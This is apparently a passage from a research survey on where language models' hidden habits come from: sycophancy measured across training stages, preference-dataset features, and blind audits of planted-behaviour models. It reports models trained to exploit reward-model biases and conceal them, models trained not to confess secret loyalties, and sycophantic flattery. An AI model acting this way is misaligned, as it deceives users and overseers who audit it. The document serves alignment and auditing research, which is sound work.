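- In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause. The examples suggest that sustainability simply had nothing to do with the questions. A reward model could still learn to mark it down where it matters.
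- Also in Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points lost 48 points. But the researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, and a model trained on everyone's choices would give those people lists as well.

The preferences in these datasets also conflict. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance, while raters in Community Alignment disfavoured them. Developers often mix such datasets, which makes the resulting habits harder to predict.

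Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model trained on the same choices to see how much of the raters' behaviour the features capture. They measured both by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. That is a lot for about four readable features per pair, but the third that remains unexplained could include an unwanted assumption.

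Some raters in Community Alignment wrote down the reasons for their choices, which the method never used. In 60% of cases, at least one of the pair's active features matched the stated reason, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) describes an earlier method that asks a language model for a short list of principles that would reproduce raters' choices. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, that earlier method found fewer significant preferences and missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena.

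The effects are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that a feature caused anyone's choice. That uncertainty matters less than usual for this question, because a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it reflects the rater's reasons.

The method can also show what a model can't learn from a preference dataset. If both answers in every pair share a feature, choosing between them can't count for or against it. For example, if both answers to a question about a hospital assume that the nurse is a woman, raters who dislike the assumption can't show it by choosing one over the other. Preference tuning may therefore leave many assumptions from earlier stages largely unchanged.

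### Changing the labels

Movva and colleagues tested cause and effect in one experiment. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels so that the refusal became the preferred answer. They trained a reward model with 3 billion weights and tested it on RewardBench 2, where it had to pick the best of several answers. It got 8.9% of the safety questions right with the original labels, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and 46.2% with 1,000 labels swapped. Its scores in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, did not clearly change.

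Since only the labels changed, this is direct evidence that raters' choices gave the reward model its preference for unsafe answers. The researchers did not train a chatbot with either reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that preference would have reached a chatbot's answers.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied what a language model itself learns from preference data. They kept two Gemma 2 models fixed and trained a small add-on that could only strengthen or weaken sparse autoencoder features at one layer, so they could see which features the training used. They then switched off the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured how much worse the model did on the preference objective.

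| Model | Loss with all changes | Without changes to features for honesty, safety and ethics | Without changes to features for style and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

A higher loss means the group mattered more. In both models, the features for style and formatting mattered more than those for honesty, safety and ethics. Switching off the style changes undid more than half of the add-on's improvement in the smaller model, but only about a fifth in the larger one. An add-on at one layer only approximates ordinary preference tuning, and this one was rather destructive, since the larger model's score on school arithmetic fell from 76% to zero. The researchers also used a version of the dataset with ratings from a reward model, not directly from people.

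### Sycophancy at each stage of training

These studies show what preference data can teach. Whether preference tuning is in fact where models get their sycophancy is a separate question, and Yang and colleagues tested it on three families of open models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights, Olmo 3 with 7 billion and Tülu 3 with 8 billion. The developers of all three released a version from the end of each stage, so the researchers could give every version the same tests:

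- **SycEval** covers questions with right answers. After the model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly, the user objects, sometimes claiming expertise or citing an invented paper. The score is the share of objections that make the model switch to a wrong answer.
- **The Perez test** covers opinions. Users describe themselves and their views, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that take the user's side, so 50% is neutral.
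- **ELEPHANT** covers personal advice, including replies to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. A judge model marks whether the answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

The table gives the scores as percentages. A higher score means more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
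|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
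| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT version's score is at least 92% of the model's score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On ELEPHANT, by far the largest increase comes with SFT. The usual account is therefore incomplete for these models.

The 92% figure slightly overstates the case because it counts from zero, whereas a model that isn't sycophantic scores 50% on the Perez test. Tülu 3 ends preference tuning 42 points above 50%. About 22 of those points were present after pre-training, SFT added 13 and preference tuning added 7, so the stages before preference tuning still account for 83% of the excess. On the test's philosophy questions, however, Tülu's score rose by only 1 point during SFT and by 13 during preference tuning.

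Yang and colleagues' averages for ELEPHANT also leave out some large changes, because they cover only four of the seven measures. Among the omitted measures, preference tuning raised how often models avoid giving direct guidance to Reddit posters who were in the wrong, by 18 points in Olmo 3 and 16 in Tülu 3. Acceptance of those posters' premises fell by 17 points in Olmo 3. Preference tuning seems to have changed the form of the sycophancy more than its overall level.

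The largest late increase came after preference tuning, when Olmo 3's score on the Perez test rose by almost 12 points in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues count this stage separately from preference tuning, but in Olmo 3 Think, another language model graded some of the answers during it. If the version tested here was trained similarly, some of the increase could also come from the grading model's preferences.

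The scores for the pre-trained models are the least reliable. These models often failed to produce a usable answer, and only 15 to 48% of their ELEPHANT responses were coherent and relevant. Their SycEval prompt also ended with "Revised Answer:", which encourages a changed answer, whereas later versions were given only the user's objection. The apparent fall in sycophancy between pre-training and SFT may be partly due to this difference in prompts.

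A high score after SFT also leaves little room for preference tuning to raise it. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 92% of the time before preference tuning, so the test can't show what the same tuning would have done to a model that started near 50%.

### Scoring the training data for sycophancy

To find out which data was responsible, Yang and colleagues used the sycophancy direction that they had extracted from each model's activations. They ran samples of training text from every stage through the final model and scored each example x:

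s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v

Here ā(x) is the average activation over the example, μ is the average over all the sampled training data, and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. A positive score means the example activates the direction more than typical training data does.

SFT and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3 (0.025 for both). Preference data scored somewhat higher in Olmo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower in Tülu 3 (0.001 against 0.014). But the models were trained on far more SFT examples than preference pairs (43 times as many for SmolLM3, 17 times for Olmo 3 and 7 times for Tülu 3). In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

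Yang and colleagues say these scores are suggestive but don't prove causation. Like Kowal and colleagues' vector filter, the scores measure resemblance to the trait, not the effect of training.

The direction may partly track a friendly tone as well as sycophancy. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain cheerful words and named people. The highest-scoring dataset for Olmo 3 consists of arithmetic problems, such as one in which a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cows. For SmolLM3, it consists of summaries, such as one reporting that Michael "is pleased with the progress".

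It also works better in some models than in others. Adding it to the activations raised a judge's 0-to-100 sycophancy rating by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20 in Tülu 3, but by less than 1 in Olmo 3 at the layer used for scoring. Subtracting it lowered Olmo's rating by 11 points. In Tülu 3, scoring the datasets with the pre-trained and final versions of the model produced very different rankings, with a correlation of only 0.18.

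Comparing the number of examples is also problematic because SFT trains a model to imitate everything in an answer, whereas preference tuning pushes it towards whatever distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. Preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, by 0.020 to 0.025 on average, so preference tuning did select for the direction. A pair that differs mainly in agreement could teach a model more about agreement than many SFT examples in which agreement is incidental.

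### Whose preferences the models learned

Much of the preference data for these models seems to come from other models, although Yang and colleagues describe preference tuning as training on pairs labelled by people. One of the four groups in Olmo 3's data is called "llm_judged", and the names of two others refer to synthetic context and "self talk". The title of a SmolLM3 dataset includes the names of a large and a small Qwen model. These names are consistent with how the Olmo team built the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think, though they aren't proof.

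If so, the study shows that preference tuning with largely model-made data added little sycophancy to these three models. It doesn't show how much human ratings would have added. In ChatGPT, the thumbs-up signal came directly from users, and the effect was large enough that OpenAI withdrew the update.

Human preferences may also have reached the open models indirectly, through the SFT data. Language models that had already been through preference tuning wrote many of the SFT answers. If raters at one company rewarded flattery, its model could have written flattering answers that another company then used for SFT. The second company's model would then learn sycophancy during SFT, even though the sycophancy began with human feedback. Yang and colleagues say their evidence can't rule this out.

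ELEPHANT provides tentative evidence for this. Ordinary people validated the user's feelings when answering 19% of the open-ended advice questions, while the three models did so for 65 to 84% after SFT. The models evidently didn't learn to validate feelings this often from data resembling everyday human advice, though people hired to write ideal chatbot answers might also be more validating than usual.

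As a first check on human preferences, Yang and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies, using users' votes to determine which reply in each pair was preferred. The preferred replies scored only 0.006 to 0.010 higher on the sycophancy direction, a quarter to a half of the difference in the models' own preference data. The preferred reply had the higher score in about 52% of pairs. But Reddit voters are a poor proxy for the people who rate chatbots. Movva and colleagues analysed data from the same collection and found that its voters favour a critical stance, unlike the raters in Community Alignment. Reddit voters are also judging replies to somebody else, so they have less reason to reward flattery.

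The three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and larger models may learn different things from the same preferences. Yang and colleagues also studied only sycophancy, and the answer could easily differ for other traits. The habit of using bullet points seems likely to come from raters' choices, since raters strongly favour them. An assumption about nurses probably comes from pre-training, because that is where the relevant texts are. Neither guess has been tested in the way sycophancy was.

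### An experiment that would decide

The two accounts are largely compatible. In the formula for preference tuning, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. Earlier training, including SFT, sets the old odds, and raters influence the factor. The old odds could therefore already favour agreement, and a badly chosen reward could still make the problem worse, as it did with GPT-4o.

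They disagree about what would happen if one of the two were different, and Yang and colleagues' comparison of released models can't show this, because they retrained nothing. A direct test would start from a single pre-trained model and vary both stages. Researchers would prepare three sets of SFT answers to the same prompts: the usual model-written answers, the same answers with flattery and unwarranted agreement edited out, and answers written by people. They would follow each with four kinds of preference tuning:

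- none;
- tuning on human picks;
- tuning on human picks with some labels swapped, so that agreeing with the user no longer helps an answer win;
- tuning on a model's picks between the same answers.

This gives 12 versions of the model, and each would need several training runs because results vary by chance.

Raters' preferences would be enough to cause sycophancy if training on human picks made the model sycophantic even after SFT on the edited answers, and the swapped labels prevented it. If SFT on the edited answers kept sycophancy low whatever the preference data, the usual account would be wrong for that model. Comparing the answers written by people with those written by models would show whether SFT passes on a habit from older chatbots.

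Either human feedback or earlier training might also be enough by itself to produce sycophancy, just as many different small sets of bad advice were each enough to produce misalignment. If so, no one could say what percentage of the sycophancy came from human feedback, and a developer who cleaned up only one stage would see little improvement.

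## How to tell whether a reported influence is the real one

Every method for surfacing hidden influences produces a plausible explanation. A ranked list of documents usually includes some that fit the answer, a reading of an activation is in fluent English, and a model's written reasoning looks like an ordinary argument. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the true explanation, so these explanations can't be checked against it.

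The main way to check a reported influence is to create a case where somebody knows the real one. Researchers train a model to have a certain hidden trait and give it to investigators who don't know what the trait is. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", or more plainly, a planted-behaviour model. Sindlinger and colleagues used a related idea when they removed sentences with a known property from a model's training text.

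### The exercise of Marks and colleagues

Several later studies build on a planted-behaviour model and a blind auditing exercise from Marks and colleagues (2025). The model is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its hidden trait is that it tries to do whatever it believes a reward model will score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the training planted this trait in two stages:

1. The pre-training text included invented documents about a research paper that doesn't exist, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
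2. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

This design separates the model's habits from the reason behind them. An investigator who notices chocolate in every recipe has found only a habit. To succeed, the investigator has to discover that the model has learned about the supposed errors in reward models and is exploiting them.

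The techniques in the study included sparse autoencoders and two unusual ways of prompting, in which the model wrote the user's next message or continued plain text outside a conversation. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams found the hidden objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. The exercise is therefore good evidence that people who have a model's training data can find the cause of its habits, but much weaker evidence about what an outsider could learn from a commercial chatbot.

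### Auditing agents on the same model

Later studies replaced the human teams with auditing agents, which are language models that question the target model and use tools to examine it. Bricken and colleagues found that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may work here mainly as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text.

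The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text that excluded the invented documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it did not know about the original exercise. In some runs, it could also search the target model's training data.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder |
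|---|---|
| None | Success in 12 to 15% of runs, against under 3% without it |
| Pre-training text only | No benefit, because searching the text already worked well |
| Text from all stages | More successes than without it |

The percentages come from Anthropic's announcement of the method. In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found readings that described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help with any set of training data. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reason the model added it.

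Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents limited to the pre-training text. They seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from later stages of training, so they mostly searched there and missed the documents about the Oxford paper.

The natural language autoencoder clearly helped, but even with it, agents without training data failed at least 85% of the time. It also didn't significantly increase the number of separate habits they found. Three choices in the experiment make the result harder to apply to an ordinary model:

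- **The layer.** The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reason behind them. Someone auditing an ordinary model would not know which layer to choose.
- **The verbalizer.** The part of the autoencoder that writes the readings started as a copy of the target model, so it had itself learned from the invented documents. It may have recalled them instead of finding them in the activation. That would still help an auditor, but it would make the test weaker evidence that the method reads activations accurately.
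- **The grading.** Claude Opus 4.6 judged the agents' reports using a rubric from the earlier work. The researchers added a clause to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rubric undervalued. The change may be fair, and they checked the grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand, but it favours the kind of tool they were testing.

### Fifty-six models with known traits

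Success on one planted trait could depend on something specific to that trait. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 traits that included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each trait in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the trait and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having the trait.

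Many of these models readily confessed when asked. To make the test more realistic, the researchers trained them not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or by using a method that also penalized confessions.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and the table shows how often it succeeded when it also had one other tool.

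| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

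The three most successful tools needed no access to the model's activations. They worked best on models trained on documents, where plain-text continuation revealed the trait more than 80% of the time. The gains were much smaller for models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when that training had also penalized confessions.

The tools that use activations showed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. Activation oracles were among the better tools, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Natural language autoencoders were not tested.

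Some tools that gave useful evidence on their own did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons: the agent underused the tool, couldn't separate relevant output from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. Someone investigating an ordinary model would also face the last two problems, and might see the correct explanation in a tool's output but still prefer another.

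The scoring was also generous, because the agent finished each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. For an ordinary model, the same procedure would leave ten plausible explanations and no way to tell which, if any, was true.

### The same trait, trained in differently

The AuditBench results suggest that how researchers plant a trait affects how easily others can find it. But the benchmark's models also varied in how strongly they showed their traits, and a stronger trait may simply be easier to notice. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference in strength.

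The researchers used two models with about a billion weights each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and three harmless traits: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They planted each trait by seven methods. In six, they trained the finished model further on conversations, documents or preference pairs, with or without unrelated text mixed in. In the seventh, they worked the trait into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used and repeated that stage of training. This "integrated" method comes closest to how a model might acquire a habit in ordinary preference tuning.

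The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the models showed a given trait about equally often. For example, all the models with the Italian-food trait recommended Italian dishes in a similar share of conversations about food. With few exceptions, the rates were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's.

They also trained "student" models on answers from the models with planted traits, always using a student from the other model family. The table shows how often an investigator that didn't know the trait could identify it using an activation oracle.

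| How the model acquired the trait | Average success with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Activation steering and two methods that turn activations into likely words also gave widely varying results. No training method was consistently the easiest to detect, and the ranking sometimes changed with the trait or the base model. Chance in training probably doesn't explain this variation, because retraining the models with the cake trait on reordered data hardly changed the scores.

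One possible explanation is that the added training data is stylistically unnatural. A model trained on thousands of texts about submarines may carry traces of that unusual collection everywhere, and the tools may detect those traces more than the habit itself. A student model learns from its teacher's ordinary-looking answers, so it would not pick up the same traces.

Minder and colleagues (2026) found that a planted trait became reliably harder to see when they mixed unrelated data into the training, even with only one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones. Szablewski and colleagues later mixed the two in equal amounts and did not find a reliable effect. In eight comparisons with OLMo, mixing made the activation oracle substantially less successful in two, made it substantially more successful in two, and made little difference in four. Mixing in unrelated data can therefore hide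 a trait, but it does not guarantee a realistic test.

### What this means for traits from ordinary training

Models pick up ordinary traits without anyone planting them through a concentrated set of examples. A model might pick up an assumption about nurses from texts scattered throughout its pre-training data, or a habit from another model's answers during supervised fine-tuning. In tests by Szablewski and colleagues, the two methods closest to ordinary training, the integrated method and learning from another model, usually produced traits that were hard to detect. The researchers expect traits from earlier training stages to be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

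The most successful methods in their study also compared the changed model with the original, a comparison that can't isolate an assumption from pre-training.

Success rates on planted traits are therefore likely to overstate how well the same tools work on ordinary ones. This matters most when a tool finds nothing. For example, an investigator might think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden trait, and use a tool that never gives a false alarm. If the tool detects 41% of such traits and finds nothing, the probability falls to 37%, which is 0.59 / (0.59 + 1). If it detects only 11%, the probability falls to 47%, so the search barely changes the investigator's estimate. The detection rate for ordinary traits is unknown.

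The study gives only limited grounds for pessimism, because its models were very small and the traits were trivial. Some ordinary habits are also easy to find without special tools. In AuditBench, an agent that could only chat with the models reliably identified flattery and self-promotion, because they showed up in ordinary answers.

Investigators may also be able to pass some planted-behaviour tests without much insight into the model. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) used 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 ordinary documents, along with the text around each activation. An agent then took an activation from one of the 20 models, looked up the most similar stored activations, and guessed the secret word from the theme of their texts.

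This single lookup succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 80% for an activation oracle and 51% for a sparse autoencoder. Guesses closely related to the word, such as "music" for "song", also counted as successes. The lookup uses the model's activations rather than guessing from the prompt. But it only has to recognize one topic, whereas an assumption such as "nurses are women" links two.

### Checking an explanation against training history

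Planted traits test a method, but they can't confirm its explanation of a particular ordinary answer. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose checking explanations against how the model developed. They distinguish why a model gave an answer from why it acquired the behaviour behind it. Most research on the internal workings of models examines a finished model, so it can address only why the model gave the answer.

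Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders give plausible interpretations of a language model whose weights are still random. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier found the same for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. These interpretations can't describe anything learned in training, because a network with random weights hasn't been trained. They may instead reflect patterns in the input, which can survive a pass through random weights, or readers' expectations.

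This suggests an easy control for anyone with an open model. The investigator applies the same method to a copy with random weights, and counts a feature as evidence of a learned assumption only if the copy lacks it. Passing this control is necessary but not sufficient, because a trained network can also contain structures that serve no useful function.

Neurons that respond to only one class of input looked like a promising way to explain what a network does, until Leavitt and Morcos found that they harm its performance. Ranadive and colleagues later showed that these neurons are left over from early training. Someone who examined only the finished network could easily have thought it relied on them.

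Training history can also provide positive evidence. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax rather suddenly, shortly before their grammar improves. The order alone did not prove causation, so they changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement. Biderman and colleagues recommend repeating training with different random choices. High-level mechanisms often recur at different model sizes and points in training, but the individual neurons involved vary, so an explanation that depends on one neuron may hold for only one training run.

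To check a hidden assumption this way, researchers would find out when it first appears in training, predict which data taught it, and retrain with that data changed. Yang and colleagues made a start by measuring sycophancy after each training stage, which ruled out preference tuning as its only origin in the models they tested. Finding faulty translations consistent with Claude's switches into Russian was another partial check, but it did not include retraining.

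Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes for harmful behaviour are often necessary, even when no one understands how the behaviour arose, but they warn that a fix can leave the cause in place. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The images became more varied, but the association remained in the model, and the added words became a second hidden influence on the images.

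The more practical difficulty is that this kind of check requires access to the training data, which few developers release, as well as saved versions of the model from throughout training and enough computing power to train it again.

### Building attribution into the model

If explanations of finished models are hard to verify, developers could train models that are easier to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion weights and can attribute any part of its output to input words, named concepts and training data.

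The concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, ranging from broad subjects such as sports to a text's tone. To build the library, a language model tagged short passages from 6.6 million documents, and software grouped the tags into concepts. A second model learned to apply the concepts to new text and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training data. Steerling-8B then learned to predict these labels as well as the text itself.

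Just before the model produces its output, its computation passes through a layer in which each concept has its own part. The score for a possible next word y is then an exact sum:

score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is one concept's contribution to the score, and ρ is the remainder. Suppose the score for "she" is 4.0, with 2.5 from a concept called "nursing", 1.0 from "family life" and a remainder of 0.5. Removing "nursing" at this layer would lower the score to exactly 1.5. With a sparse autoencoder, this subtraction isn't guaranteed to be exact, because the model doesn't compute its output from the autoencoder's features.

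Input attribution works by hiding one word at a time and measuring how far the score falls. Most models were not trained on text with gaps, so their output on such text may be meaningless. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, so gaps are a normal part of its input.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer adds modest overhead. It accounts for 4% of the model's weights, and they estimate that the share would be below 1% in the largest models. After training on about 1.35 trillion tokens, Steerling-8B scored within roughly 10% of the average for similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ from it in many other ways, so comparing smaller models trained with and without the layer is a better test of its effect. Over a thousandfold range of computation, the layer slightly reduced efficiency,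 and the loss did not grow with scale. All these figures come from the developer.

The guarantee makes the sum exact, but the concepts' names may not be accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The reported contribution of "sports" would be correct, but a reader would never suspect that gender was involved. Similarly, a large contribution from "nursing" to the word "she" could be an assumption about women under a neutral name. Training discourages this kind of leakage but can't rule it out.

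The layers before the concept layer are also as hard to interpret as those in any other model. They determine which concepts become active, so an assumption could influence that selection and appear only as a reasonable-looking list of concepts. Assumptions in the language model that tagged the original passages may also have affected which concepts exist.

Attribution to training data is the weakest of the three. Steerling-8B retrieves training passages whose internal representations resemble that of its output, but Madsen and colleagues state that this shows similarity, not causation.

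The approach also requires labelled data and a new model, so it can't explain the chatbots people already use. Planting traits in a model would be a good way to test it. For example, researchers could teach a model like Steerling-8B to prefer Italian food. To pass the test, its list of concepts would have to show that preference, since "cooking" would apply to any recipe.
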